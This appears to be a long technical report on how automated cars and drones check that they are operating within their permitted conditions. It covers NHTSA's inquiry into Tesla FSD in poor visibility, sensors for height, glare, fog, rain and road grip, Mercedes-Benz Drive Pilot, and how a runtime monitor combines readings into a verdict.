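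The request for figures on misses and false alarms concerns a trade-off that every such detector faces. Suppose visibility is poor during 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 90 of those minutes but also raises an alert in 2% of the clear ones. It then gives 198 false alerts and 90 correct ones, so more than two in three are false, and drivers may learn to ignore the alerts. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more periods of poor visibility.

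NHTSA asks Tesla about every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking related to poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. False alarms are one plausible reason, but Tesla's explanation is not public.

The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system and to changes in the degradation detector. The agency has asked for the test records behind it, as well as the emails and meeting notes about it. The title alone is weak support for Electrek's inference that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis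 showing that radar detects what cameras miss.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, and false detections. The extension did not cover the requests on delays, detection distances, and the 2024 change to the alert.

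Neither the answers nor a decision by the agency appears to be public, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still treated the analysis as ongoing in October 2026. Much of the material may never become public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality in August 2025 for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for marked data on eight incidents, on the grounds that disclosure would show competitors how its software works.

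### Photon counting

Tesla addresses glare with a technique it calls "direct photon count". According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that this technique eliminates the degradation glare causes. The technology blog KOCPC reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, denied on the same call that strong light blinds the cameras.

Most cameras pass the sensor's raw readings through an image signal processor, which adjusts colors, removes noise and compresses the brightness range to make a picture that looks good to people. Tesla skips this step and feeds the raw readings to its neural network. According to KOCPC, a raw reading has 12 bits, or 4,096 levels of brightness, while a processed picture has 8 bits, or 256 levels, per color.

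The idea is older than the 2025 call. *Tesla FSD Perception*, a set of technical notes, quotes a release note for an early test version of FSD that mentions "10-bit photon count streams". The term "photon count" is rather loose, since Tesla's raw readings are ordinary totals of the light collected during an exposure. The sensors in *Quanta Neural Networks* (2025) do register individual photons, recording up to 100,000 times a second whether at least one has arrived at a pixel.

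Independent research supports the general approach. In *Beyond RGB*, Gamrian, Barel and colleagues (2025) argue that image processing designed for human eyes can discard information that an object detector needs, and they replace it with a module whose settings are optimized for detection. *Cross-Camera Module Training of Raw Sensor Data-Based Automotive Machine Vision* (2025) tested a detector on raw automotive images. The detector learned from a network trained on a different type of color sensor, which reduced the need for hand-labeled images. When its threshold was set to find 90% of the objects, it got a larger share of its detections right than a detector using processed images did.

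These results concern finding objects. A system can get better at that without getting better at noticing when it can't find them.

Having sixteen times as many brightness levels also adds little information about glare. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 7,500 of them on average varies by about √7,500, or 87, from one picture to the next. If the sensor saturates at 10,000 photons and spaces its levels evenly, 256 levels are 39 photons apart and 4,096 are 2.4 apart. Both steps are smaller than the random variation, so the finer scale adds little in this bright part of the picture. Raw data helps more where the processor would have turned a bright region into plain white.

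When the sensor saturates, even the raw data loses detail. Sunlight scattered by a dirty windshield reaches the sensor along with light from the road, and no later processing can identify which photons came from the road. A shorter exposure can prevent saturation, but it also captures fewer photons from the dark parts of the scene.

Fog limits what a more sensitive camera can gain. Contrast in fog falls exponentially with distance, so an object that has full contrast at close range stays visible up to

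d = ln(1/C)/β,

where C is the smallest contrast the system can detect and β measures the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per meter, a system that needs 5% contrast sees 100 m. One that needs only 2.5% sees 123 m. Even a system sixteen times as sensitive as the first would see only 192 m, less than twice as far.

No public test shows whether photon counting removes the effect of glare on FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results, the software and hardware versions that include the technique, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. The agency also asked whether Tesla adjusted the degradation detector's thresholds because of photon counting. If the network can work with poorer images than before, the old thresholds may trigger warnings too early, but if Tesla relaxed them too far, the warnings will come too late.

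Low contrast is also a problem without glare. In October 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that small, dark animals on gray asphalt are still hard for the cameras to detect at night, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*.

### Conflicting sensors

Musk has also argued that radar makes a vision system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). If two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to use, and a poor radar may cause it to brake for a vehicle that isn't there. Musk added that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

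An extra sensor improves driving decisions only if the software gives its readings the right weight, and a radar that often reports echoes from bridges as obstacles can do more harm than good. A visibility monitor has an easier task. If the radar reports a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera reports none, the driving software must decide whether to brake, but the monitor only has to detect that something may be wrong and alert the driver. That alert is reasonable whichever sensor is at fault. The disagreement is therefore useful to the monitor, though a radar with many false echoes would also cause many false alerts.

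Musk's objection seems to apply mainly to the radars Tesla had. In messages that Electrek published, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's editor replied that high-definition radars were already available, and reports that Musk didn't respond to this. The disagreement is therefore partly about what suppliers could offer in 2021, and what they offer may have changed since.

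The comparison with human eyes is probably the better defense of image-based monitoring. People recognize fog, glare and dust by sight, and a network could learn to do the same. However, drivers also crash in fog and often misjudge how fast they can safely drive in it.

### Cost and the safety record

Cameras are cheap, which matters to a company that sells cars to the public. On Tesla's April 2025 earnings call (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*), Musk estimated that a Tesla costs roughly a fifth to a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and criticized Waymo's "expensive sensor suite". Yeniçağ reports that the suite has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars.

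The estimate compares whole cars, and Musk attributed part of the difference to Waymo's low production volume, so it is weak evidence of what adding one radar to check visibility would cost. Tesla's mass-produced cars had a radar until 2021, and Jalopnik notes that many ordinary cars use radar for adaptive cruise control. Tesla also switched off the radars in cars that already had them. This saved no hardware, so the reason must have been either the argument about signal and noise or the expense of maintaining two versions of the software.

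Tesla can also cite its crash record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the company reports about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with its estimate of 699,000 miles for the US average. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features are a fairer comparison. They travel about 2.1 million miles per major collision, so FSD goes 2.4 to 2.7 times as far.

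That is still a considerable advantage if the two groups drive on similar roads. But the record covers the software together with a supervising driver, and it averages over all conditions. If 1% of FSD's miles were in poor visibility and the collision rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only 9%, less than the difference between the ends of Tesla's own range. A visibility monitor could therefore fail badly in fog and dust without noticeably changing the average.

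### Recognizing a bad picture and measuring a condition

Another Tesla case shows that software can improve at detecting an obstructed camera. Actually Smart Summon moves a car across a parking lot while its user supervises through a phone app. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in snowy lots where snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The obstruction was visible in the video on the users' phones, so the images contained evidence of it that the software failed to use.

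In January 2025 Tesla sent out four software updates to improve blockage detection. Two of them reduce misses caused by snow or condensation. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor. It did not say how often the updated software still misses a blocked camera.

A snow-covered lens is relatively easy to detect because the picture looks nothing like a road. An ODD limit such as "visibility of at least 100 m" is harder to check because the system must estimate a distance, and two pictures on either side of the limit may look much alike. As some indication of the accuracy to expect, Song and colleagues' retrained distance network estimated distances to within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for anywhere from about half to nine-tenths of pixels.

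Suppose a network estimates visibility about as well, with roughly two-thirds of its readings within a factor of 1.25 of the truth and errors equally likely in either direction. When the true visibility is 80 m, about one reading in six will exceed 100 m, and the monitor will wrongly accept the conditions. The real accuracy could be better or worse, because visibility is a different quantity from distance.

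Developers can add a margin by requiring a reading of at least 125 m. The monitor then wrongly accepts a true visibility of 80 m only about 2% of the time, but it also rejects 43% of readings when the true visibility is 130 m, which is well within the limit. The estimator could still serve as a coarse check, because it would easily distinguish dense fog with 30 m of visibility from clear air.

Averaging the readings from many video frames would steady them only to the extent that the errors differ from frame to frame. If worn lane markings or an unusual landscape cause the network to make an error, they will usually still be in view a second later. An error in overall scale, the usual kind in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, can persist through a stretch of video even when every frame looks consistent with the last.

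## What can each additional sensor establish?

A sensor that works on a different physical principle from the camera can reveal an error that persists from frame to frame, but only in the quantity it measures. An altimeter can't detect ice, and a rain sensor can't detect a tilted camera. So an ODD monitor needs a suitable sensor for each condition, and that sensor has to be more accurate the closer the vehicle operates to a limit.

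### Position, height and viewing angle

A satellite receiver times radio signals from several satellites, converts the travel times into distances and computes the position that fits them best. It needs at least four satellites because it also has to solve for the error of its own clock. Under an open sky, an ordinary receiver's horizontal position is usually accurate to within a few meters. The height error is often one and a half to two times as large, because all the satellites it can use are above it. Live corrections from ground stations at known positions can reduce the error to a few centimeters. The receiver also computes speed, typically to within about 0.1 m/s, which is easily accurate enough to check DLR's limit of 10 m/s.

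Satellite positioning is harder in cities because buildings block some signals and reflect others, which then reach the receiver by a longer path (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*). If a reflection adds 20 m to a signal's path, the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite by 20 m.

An IMU can bridge short gaps in satellite positioning, because software can add up its accelerations to get speed and then position. Measurement errors add up too, so if an accelerometer reads 0.02 m/s² too high, the computed position is wrong by ½ × 0.02 × 10² = 1 m after 10 seconds and 36 m after a minute. Pandharipande and colleagues describe systems that limit such errors by combining satellite and IMU data with constraints on how a vehicle can move and where the map shows a road.

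Position can also indicate what the camera is likely to photograph. Torens and colleagues point out that pictures of people on grass would be poor training data for detecting people in a city. They kept DLR's drone inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around a small part of the airfield, where they could assume an even background. The position reading confirms that background only while the area looks as it did when the engineers drew the boundary, because coordinates don't reflect changes such as snow or a row of parked cars.

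#### Height above the ground

DLR subtracts terrain elevation from satellite altitude, which works only if both heights use the same vertical reference. Satellite altitude is measured from the ellipsoid, a smooth model of the Earth's surface, while many maps and some receivers give heights above sea level. In Germany, sea level is roughly 35 to 50 m above the ellipsoid, so mixing the two causes an error larger than the 30 m range of DLR's detector.

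Suppose sea level is 45 m above the ellipsoid, the ground is 130 m above the ellipsoid, and a drone flies 80 m above the ground. Its satellite altitude above the ellipsoid is 210 m, and subtracting 130 m gives the correct height of 80 m. If the receiver has already converted its altitude to sea level, it reports 165 m. Subtracting 130 m then gives 35 m, and the monitor accepts the drone even though it is 30 m above the 50 m limit. If the satellite altitude is instead measured above the ellipsoid and the map's ground elevation above sea level, a drone at 40 m appears to be at 85 m, and the monitor rejects it. Either mistake is easy to catch before takeoff, when the computed height should be close to zero.

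Ordinary errors also limit which readings the monitor can accept. If satellite altitude has a typical (one standard deviation) error of 4 m, the terrain map has one of 2 m, and the two errors are independent, the combined error is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 m. To limit wrong acceptances at the edge of the ODD to about 2%, the monitor needs a margin of two standard deviations, or 9 m, at each end. It would then accept only readings between 29 and 41 m, which excludes most of the detector's 20 to 50 m range.

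An ordinary satellite receiver can confirm that an aircraft is within the allowed range of descent angles at the start of a runway approach but not at the end, because the same altitude error changes the computed angle more at short distances. The approach cone of Cappi and colleagues allows descent paths of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. At its far end, 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, an aircraft on a 3-degree path is 291 m up, and an error of 4 m changes the computed angle by only 0.04 degrees. At the near end, 0.08 nautical miles (148 m) away, the aircraft is less than 8 m up, and the same error gives an angle of about 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, both outside the cone.

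A barometer measures air pressure, which falls by about 12 pascals per meter near the ground. Even cheap barometers register height changes of a few decimeters, so they track a climb or descent well. But pressure also changes with the weather, and a drop of 200 pascals as a front passes looks like a climb of about 17 m. A barometer zeroed at takeoff gives the height above the takeoff point, which differs from the height above the ground once the terrain rises or falls.

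A laser altimeter measures height directly by sending a pulse downward and timing the echo, which takes about 267 nanoseconds from 40 m. Its error is typically a few centimeters to a decimeter, so the monitor could use nearly the whole range from 20 to 50 m. The beam tilts with the vehicle, so a true height of 40 m reads as 40.6 m at a tilt of 10 degrees and as 46.2 m at 30 degrees. The software can correct this error with the attitude from the IMU. Fog can return a false echo, and smooth water may reflect the pulse away from the receiver.

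A radar altimeter does the same with radio waves and works in fog. Its error at low heights is typically around a meter or less. Because its beam is wide, it may measure the distance to a nearby treetop or container rather than to the ground directly below.

Altimeters and terrain maps can give different heights even when both are accurate. If an air taxi hovers 40 m above a landing pad on a 30 m building, its height is 70 m according to a map of bare terrain and 40 m according to an altimeter. A person detector needs the distance to the surface where people stand, so the altimeter reading is more useful here. DLR's drone carried a front-mounted lidar for another project, but its monitor relied on the map.

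#### Viewing angle

An IMU determines roll and pitch by combining accelerometers, which provide a steady reference by measuring the direction of gravity, with gyroscopes, which follow fast rotations but drift over time. In steady flight, the inexpensive IMUs in small drones are usually accurate to within a degree or two. Heading is less accurate because turning on the spot doesn't change the measured direction of gravity, so the software needs a compass or the direction of travel from the satellite receiver.

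The accelerometers can't separate gravity from the vehicle's own acceleration. Speeding up at 1 m/s² shifts the apparent vertical by 5.8 degrees, more than half of the 10 degrees that DLR's ODD allows. Torens and colleagues set that limit because a drone with a fixed camera tilts when it speeds up or slows down. The accelerometers are therefore least reliable when the angle changes most. For those few seconds, the software has to rely on the gyroscopes, or calculate the vehicle's acceleration from satellite speed and subtract it from the accelerometer readings.

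An IMU on the airframe measures the airframe's angle, so the software must add the camera's mounting angle to find where the camera is pointing. On two of DLR's twelve flights, the camera was tilted 45 degrees forward or backward. If the software used only the airframe's angle, it would place such a camera at 0 degrees on a level aircraft, well within the ODD.

Gyroscopes can also help predict motion blur, which a speed limit alone can't rule out because rotation blurs the image too. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels that turns at 10 degrees per second blurs the image by 0.7 pixels during a 1/500 s exposure, even if the drone is stationary.

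### Light

An ambient-light sensor is a photodiode, a component whose current rises in proportion to the light that falls on it. It measures a very wide range of light levels, and an error of 10 or 20% hardly matters when an overcast sky gives a hundredth of the light of bright sun. It also has no automatic exposure, which in a camera hides that difference.

A light sensor's reading applies only to the sensor's location and the direction it faces. A sensor on top of a drone can be in full sun while the courtyard below is in deep shadow, and a car's sensor may register daylight just before the road enters a tunnel. A single photodiode also adds up all the light it receives, so its reading doesn't distinguish a uniformly bright sky from a low sun that will dazzle the camera.

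An upward-facing light sensor, combined with the camera's exposure log, can distinguish snow under cloud from asphalt under a brighter sky. The sensor measures how much light reaches the ground, and the log shows how much the ground reflects. If both surfaces reflect the same amount of light but the asphalt receives eight times as much, its reflectance is one eighth of the snow's.

#### Where the sun is

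A monitor can compute the sun's position without measuring any light. The sun's height above the horizon, h, follows from

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H,

where φ is the latitude, δ the sun's declination (its angle north or south of the equator, which depends on the date), and H the hour angle, which grows by 15 degrees for every hour after solar noon. A satellite receiver supplies the position and a very accurate time.

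At 52 degrees north in late March, the sun's declination δ is about 0. Five hours after solar noon, the hour angle H is 75 degrees, so sin h = 0.616 × 0.259 = 0.159, and the sun is 9 degrees above the horizon. A similar formula gives its compass direction as 258 degrees, slightly south of west. If a car drives in that direction and its camera's view extends 15 degrees above the horizon, the sun will be in the picture. If the car drives due south, the sun is 78 degrees to the right, outside the view of most forward cameras.

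The sun's height and direction can be calculated to within a small fraction of a degree, so most of the error in predicting glare comes from the camera's measured heading and pitch. A heading error of 5 degrees matters only when the sun is near the edge of the view. The formula's main weakness is that it predicts only where glare is possible. Clouds, buildings or hills may block the sun, and a wet road or glass front can reflect it into a camera that faces away from it. A light sensor can at least help rule out glare under heavy cloud.

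Software with a map of the route can also make this prediction for the next bend. A car at 108 km/h reaches a bend 600 m ahead in 20 seconds, which is ample time for an alert. An image-based detector like the one NHTSA is investigating can detect glare only once it reaches the lens.

The same calculation could provide the daylight check that DLR's ODD monitor lacks, since the drone already has a satellite receiver. A rule requiring the sun to be above the horizon would need only a few lines of software, but it would not detect darkness caused by a thunderstorm at noon.

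### Rain, fog and dust

#### Rain sensors and wipers

An optical rain sensor sits behind the windshield and shines infrared light into the glass at an angle of about 45 degrees. Dry glass reflects all of this light back to a detector, because total reflection occurs at angles above about 41 degrees. Where a drop of water touches the glass, that threshold rises to about 61 degrees, so some of the light escapes into the water. The more drops there are, the weaker the returning light.

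A rain sensor measures how wet a few square centimeters of glass are. This is enough to control the wipers, but it gives only a rough estimate of rainfall in millimeters per hour. The sensor registers spray from a truck as rain, and it may miss thin fog because the glass stays too dry.

Wiper activity is a convenient substitute for a direct rain measurement, since a car's other software can usually read the wiper setting. Fast wiping suggests heavy rain, but this evidence is indirect because the rain sensor controls the wipers in automatic mode and the driver controls them in manual mode. Washing insects off the windshield also produces a false signal.

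#### From attenuation to visibility

Contrast falls with distance d as exp(−βd), where β is the attenuation coefficient of the air. If visibility is defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, it equals ln(20)/β ≈ 3.0/β, or 100 m for β = 0.03 per meter. The 5% threshold is a convention, and some sources use 2%, which gives 3.9/β, or 130 m in the same fog. An ODD that requires "visibility of at least 120 m" needs to state the threshold, because this fog would fail the requirement at 5% and meet it at 2%.

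A lidar can measure β because fog droplets reflect part of each pulse back to it. After the software corrects for echoes weakening with the square of the distance r, the signal from evenly spread fog falls as exp(−2βr), with the 2 because the light travels out and back. If the corrected signal from 40 m is 30% of the signal from 20 m, then β = ln(1/0.3)/(2 × 20) = 0.03 per meter.

This requires the full waveform, a record of how the returning light changes over time, but many automotive lidars output only the distance and strength of a few distinct echoes. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides full-waveform recordings, mainly for finding objects hidden in fog. Its real-world recordings were all made in artificial fog, so they can't show how well a method works in the uneven banks of natural fog.

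Converting a lidar's β into camera visibility assumes that the air weakens infrared and visible light equally, which is reasonable for fog. Fine smoke usually weakens visible light more, so the converted value would overstate the camera's visibility.

A lidar is a sensitive fog detector partly because fog sharply reduces its range. Suppose a lidar can detect a certain object up to 200 m away in clear air. The echo weakens with exp(−2βr)/r², so in fog with β = 0.03 per meter, it can detect the same object only up to about 48 m. A camera that needs 5% contrast could still detect a high-contrast object at 100 m in the same fog. A lidar that is useful for confirming visibility may therefore be less useful for driving in fog.

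#### Echoes from drops and flakes

Even a lidar that doesn't record full waveforms detects echoes from raindrops and snowflakes, which appear as stray points in the air. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) presents a filter that identifies these echoes because they tend to be weak and have few neighbors, whereas a car or wall returns a dense group of points. The filter adjusts its thresholds with distance, because weather echoes are distributed differently near the sensor and far from it. On WADS, a set of lidar recordings from winter driving, precision (the share of removed points that were weather) and recall (the share of weather points removed) both stayed above 90%.

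Yan and Bengtsson's filter removes snow points to clean up the data for object detection. A monitor could instead count the removed points to measure snowfall, although their percentages don't measure how well that would work. Suppose 5,000 points in a scan of 100,000 come from snow. With precision and recall both at 90%, the filter removes 4,500 snow points and 500 others. In clear weather it would still remove about 500 points if its error rate stayed the same, so the 5,000 removed in heavy snow would stand out. Light snow that causes only 100 echoes would be too hard to distinguish from the filter's errors.

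Other researchers have used a probabilistic model to estimate rainfall from sequences of lidar scans, according to the survey of earlier work in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022). For aircraft, airport instruments are a better-established source because they measure visibility beside the runway and controllers can pass the value on by radio. These instruments cover only the air near them, so a fog bank further along the approach can go unreported.

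#### Radar

Some kinds of weather affect radar much more than others. An automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimeter across, far too small to scatter these waves much, but raindrops are a few millimeters across. Consistent with this, *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) reports that rain and snow can affect radar signals considerably, while dust and smoke have little effect.

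Radar is useful for driving in fog because it produces much the same picture in clear air and in fog with 50 m of visibility, but for the same reason it cannot measure fog directly. Comparing radar with camera images can still reveal poor visibility when the radar detects a vehicle that the camera misses, but on an empty road the comparison gives the monitor no information.

There is also less evidence on radar in bad weather than its reputation suggests. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, calls radar relatively robust but finds few radar datasets recorded in varied weather. One notable dataset contains about three hours of recordings, with more than 200,000 labeled road users.

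### Road surface

Road grip depends on the contact between tire and road, so a car can measure it best through its wheels. When a car brakes or accelerates, its tires slip slightly, and the wheels turn slower or faster than they would if they rolled freely. Software compares wheel speed with the car's true speed to estimate the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest braking force the tires can transmit divided by the car's weight. Typical values are 0.8 or more on dry asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 on packed snow and around 0.1 on ice.

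Driving at constant speed reveals almost nothing about μ, because it uses very little of the available grip. Braking at 1 m/s² without skidding shows only that μ is at least 1/9.8, or about 0.1, and μ can be that high on some icy roads. Braking at 3 m/s² without skidding shows that μ is at least 0.3, which rules out ice, but repeating that test every few hundred meters would be uncomfortable for passengers. The actual limit can be measured only when the wheels start to skid, as when the anti-lock brakes or stability control intervene.

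Some methods try to estimate the friction coefficient μ from the tiny wheel slip in gentle driving, but other factors change wheel speed by similar amounts. If wear reduces a wheel's radius from 320 mm to 319 mm, the wheel turns 0.3% faster at the same vehicle speed, which can look like 0.3% slip. Even a perfect estimate describes only the road under the car, so it can't show whether a bridge 100 m ahead is icy.

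#### Wetness and temperature

Infrared sensors can examine the road surface without braking. Water and ice both absorb some infrared wavelengths much more strongly than others, but in slightly different proportions. A sensor can therefore classify a patch of road as dry, wet or icy by shining several wavelengths at it and comparing the reflections. The sensor does not measure grip, which also depends on the tires, and it usually covers only a small patch close to the car.

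An acoustic sensor in the wheel arch picks up the sound of water the tire throws against the bodywork. It responds to water on the road rather than in the air, so it can detect a wet road after the rain has stopped. At walking pace the tire throws up too little water to detect, and loose gravel can make a similar noise.

Yu and colleagues infer grip from rain instead. In their model, rain intensity and road slope determine the depth of the water film, and μ falls from 0.61 with no film towards 0.40 as the film deepens. At 108 km/h, this drop lengthens the braking distance from 75 m to 115 m. They then calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop within its lidar's range in that rain. If that range is 60 m and the car needs one second to react, the limit is about 77 km/h at μ = 0.61 and 65 km/h at μ = 0.40.

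Yu and colleagues also cap the speed at 6.36√p km/h, where p is the tire pressure in kilopascals. This is a rough estimate of the speed at which the tires start to float on the water, and it comes to 94 km/h at 220 kilopascals. The model is useful because it turns a weather reading into a speed the car can follow, based on what the sensors can detect rather than on human eyesight. But they tested it in simulation, and a car cannot detect ice, oil or worn tires from rain intensity.

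An air thermometer costs little and is typically accurate to about a degree. It can warn of ice but can't establish whether the road is icy, because the road may be several degrees colder than the air on a clear night, and a cold road may be dry. A monitor that uses only a thermometer to rule out ice therefore needs a limit well above 0 °C and will reject many safe roads.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

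Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot uses several of these sensors in a production car. It is a Level 3 system, so the car drives itself under stated conditions and the driver may do something else but must take over when prompted. German authorities approved it in December 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz initially offered it on 13,191 km of motorway (Mercedes-Benz, 2021). California's Department of Motor Vehicles later issued a permit for designated highways in the state (California DMV, 2023).

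The US manual, Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), limits the system to 40 mph on approved freeways. It excludes darkness, low outside temperatures, precipitation, tunnels and construction sites. It also lists the car's sensors, including cameras, radars, a lidar, ultrasonic sensors and a moisture sensor, without assigning them to the conditions. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), whose text dates from before the launch, fills in part of the picture:

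| Activation condition | Check that Mercedes-Benz describes |
|---|---|
| Approved stretch of road | Satellite positioning with live corrections, plus a separate position from mapped landmarks |
| Dry road | Wetness sensor in the wheel well |
| No heavy rain, snow or fog | "Several dedicated sensors", plus monitoring of how well the other sensors perform |
| No emergency vehicle nearby | Cameras and microphones |
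| Visible lane markings | Detection by the car's sensors; the map can bridge short gaps |
| Daylight | No particular sensor named |
| Not too cold | No particular sensor named |

The position check is the best documented. The software determines the car's position without satellites by comparing the mapped locations of signs, poles and guardrails with what the sensors detect. According to Mercedes-Benz, the combined system locates the car to within a few centimeters, which is enough to identify its lane.

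These documents describe the weather check much more vaguely. Mercedes-Benz states that the sensor in the wheel arch detects wetness on the road, but doesn't explain how it works. None of the documents gives a threshold for rain, visibility, light or temperature, so an outsider can't judge how accurate the sensors have to be.

Some of the conditions in the manual probably use the car's controls as indirect sensors. Drive Pilot requires the wipers to be on automatic, which would make their activity depend on the rain sensor rather than the driver's preference. It is unavailable while the rear fog lights are on, and drivers usually switch those on when they notice fog. It is also unavailable when the stability control intervenes, which is one of the few events that give direct evidence of poor grip.

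Clear ice is hard to detect, but air temperature is easy to measure with a thermometer. By excluding all cold weather from the ODD, Mercedes-Benz could rely on a temperature check instead of ice detection, although the system would then be unavailable on dry winter roads.

A car that monitors its sensors' performance can't always distinguish a blocked sensor from an empty landscape, because either can cause a lack of echoes. According to the manual, a message that the radar or lidar sensors are dirty can appear because of dirt, heavy rain or snow, or a long drive without other traffic, "e.g. in the desert".

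According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class and the electric EQS when it updated both cars in 2026, citing weak demand and high production costs. A later German version of the system had reached 95 km/h. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that the system came too early and that its narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit.

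Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, works in more situations, including city traffic, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Mercedes-Benz (2026) lists ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors as standard on the new S-Class. It does not list a lidar, though WardsAuto mentions one in the new system.

Reports disagree on whether Mercedes-Benz will bring back Level 3. Hindustan Times reports in *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* that the company will eventually skip it in favor of cars that need no human backup under their stated conditions. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes-Benz is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, with no release date. That wider ODD would need better evidence about rain and grip than one that excludes both rain and cold.

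### Conditions, sensors and limits

The accuracies in this table are rough values for ordinary equipment in favorable conditions.

| Condition | Sensor | Typical accuracy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite receiver | A few meters; centimeters with corrections | Blocked and reflected signals |
| Height above ground | Satellite receiver and terrain map | Several meters | Mismatched vertical references; buildings missing from the map |
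| Height above ground | Laser altimeter | Centimeters to a decimeter | Fog, smooth water, tilt |
| Height above ground | Radar altimeter | About a meter or less | Wide beam may pick up nearby objects |
| Change in height | Barometer | A few decimeters over short periods | Weather changes the pressure |
| Viewing angle | IMU | One or two degrees | Acceleration; unknown camera mounting angle |
| Brightness | Ambient-light sensor | 10 to 20% | Only local light; no direction |
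| Sun glare | Clock, position and heading | Usually limited by heading, a few degrees | Clouds, obstructions and reflections |
| Rain | Optical rain sensor | Coarse levels | Spray; small patch of glass |
| Fog or dust | Lidar | Depends on the lidar and the evenness of the fog | Needs the waveform or an object of known reflectivity |
| Fog or dust | Radar compared with camera | Yes or no, rather than a distance | Needs an object ahead |
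| Grip | Wheel speed and acceleration | A lower bound in gentle driving | Needs braking or acceleration; nothing about the road ahead |
| Wet road | Infrared or acoustic sensor | Wet or dry, sometimes icy | Does not measure grip |
| Risk of ice | Air thermometer | About 1 °C | Road may be colder than the air |

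## How are the readings combined into a verdict?

The sensors report at different moments, in different units and with different errors. An ODD monitor turns their readings into a verdict in five steps:

1. Align the readings in time with the camera image.
2. Convert them into the variables that the ODD uses, such as height above the ground.
3. Compare each variable with its permitted range.
4. Combine the results.
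5. Return "inside", "outside" or "unknown".

### From readings to a verdict

Suppose a drone takes a picture 0.2 seconds after its latest height and attitude readings. If it is climbing at 3 m/s, the height reading is off by 0.6 m, which rarely matters. If it is tilting at 20 degrees per second, the attitude reading is off by 4 degrees, which matters a good deal when the ODD allows only 10. The monitor can remove most of this error by storing time-stamped readings and interpolating between the ones just before and just after the exposure.

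Converting the readings is mostly simple arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe the problem for DLR's drone, whose ODD gives height in meters above the ground while its flight log gives altitude in millimeters above sea level. The software can subtract a fixed ground elevation, which works only over flat ground, or treat the first altitude in the log as zero, which fails if the log starts in midair.

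Broader concepts need a definition in terms of sensor readings. Torens, Gupta and colleagues quote a rule that defines light rain by limits on droplet size and rainfall rate. Some concepts are hard to define this way. For example, an ODD can exclude cobblestone roads, but a car may have no sensor that distinguishes cobblestone from concrete.

Each comparison gives "inside", "outside" or, if the reading is missing, "unknown". One violation is enough to put the system outside its ODD, whereas "inside" requires every variable to be in range. For DLR's person detector, this gives:

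| Height (20 to 50 m) | Speed (0 to 10 m/s) | Camera angle (−10° to +10°) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 6 m/s | 3° | Inside |
| 80 m | 6 m/s | No reading | Outside |
| 40 m | 6 m/s | No reading | Unknown |

Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that a system can't safely use its machine-learning component when a sensor needed for the ODD check is missing or fails. "Unknown" therefore has the same immediate consequence as "outside". It is still worth reporting separately, because a pilot who is "outside" at 80 m can descend, but can't restore a missing attitude reading by flying differently.

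Engineers can sometimes resolve an unknown verdict by stating an assumption. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, developed monitors that accept such assumptions when inputs are imprecise or missing. If the last height reading was 35 m and the drone can't climb or descend faster than 5 m/s, then one second later it must be between 30 and 40 m, which is still inside the ODD. After more than three seconds without a new reading, the possible heights extend beyond the ODD and the verdict becomes unknown.

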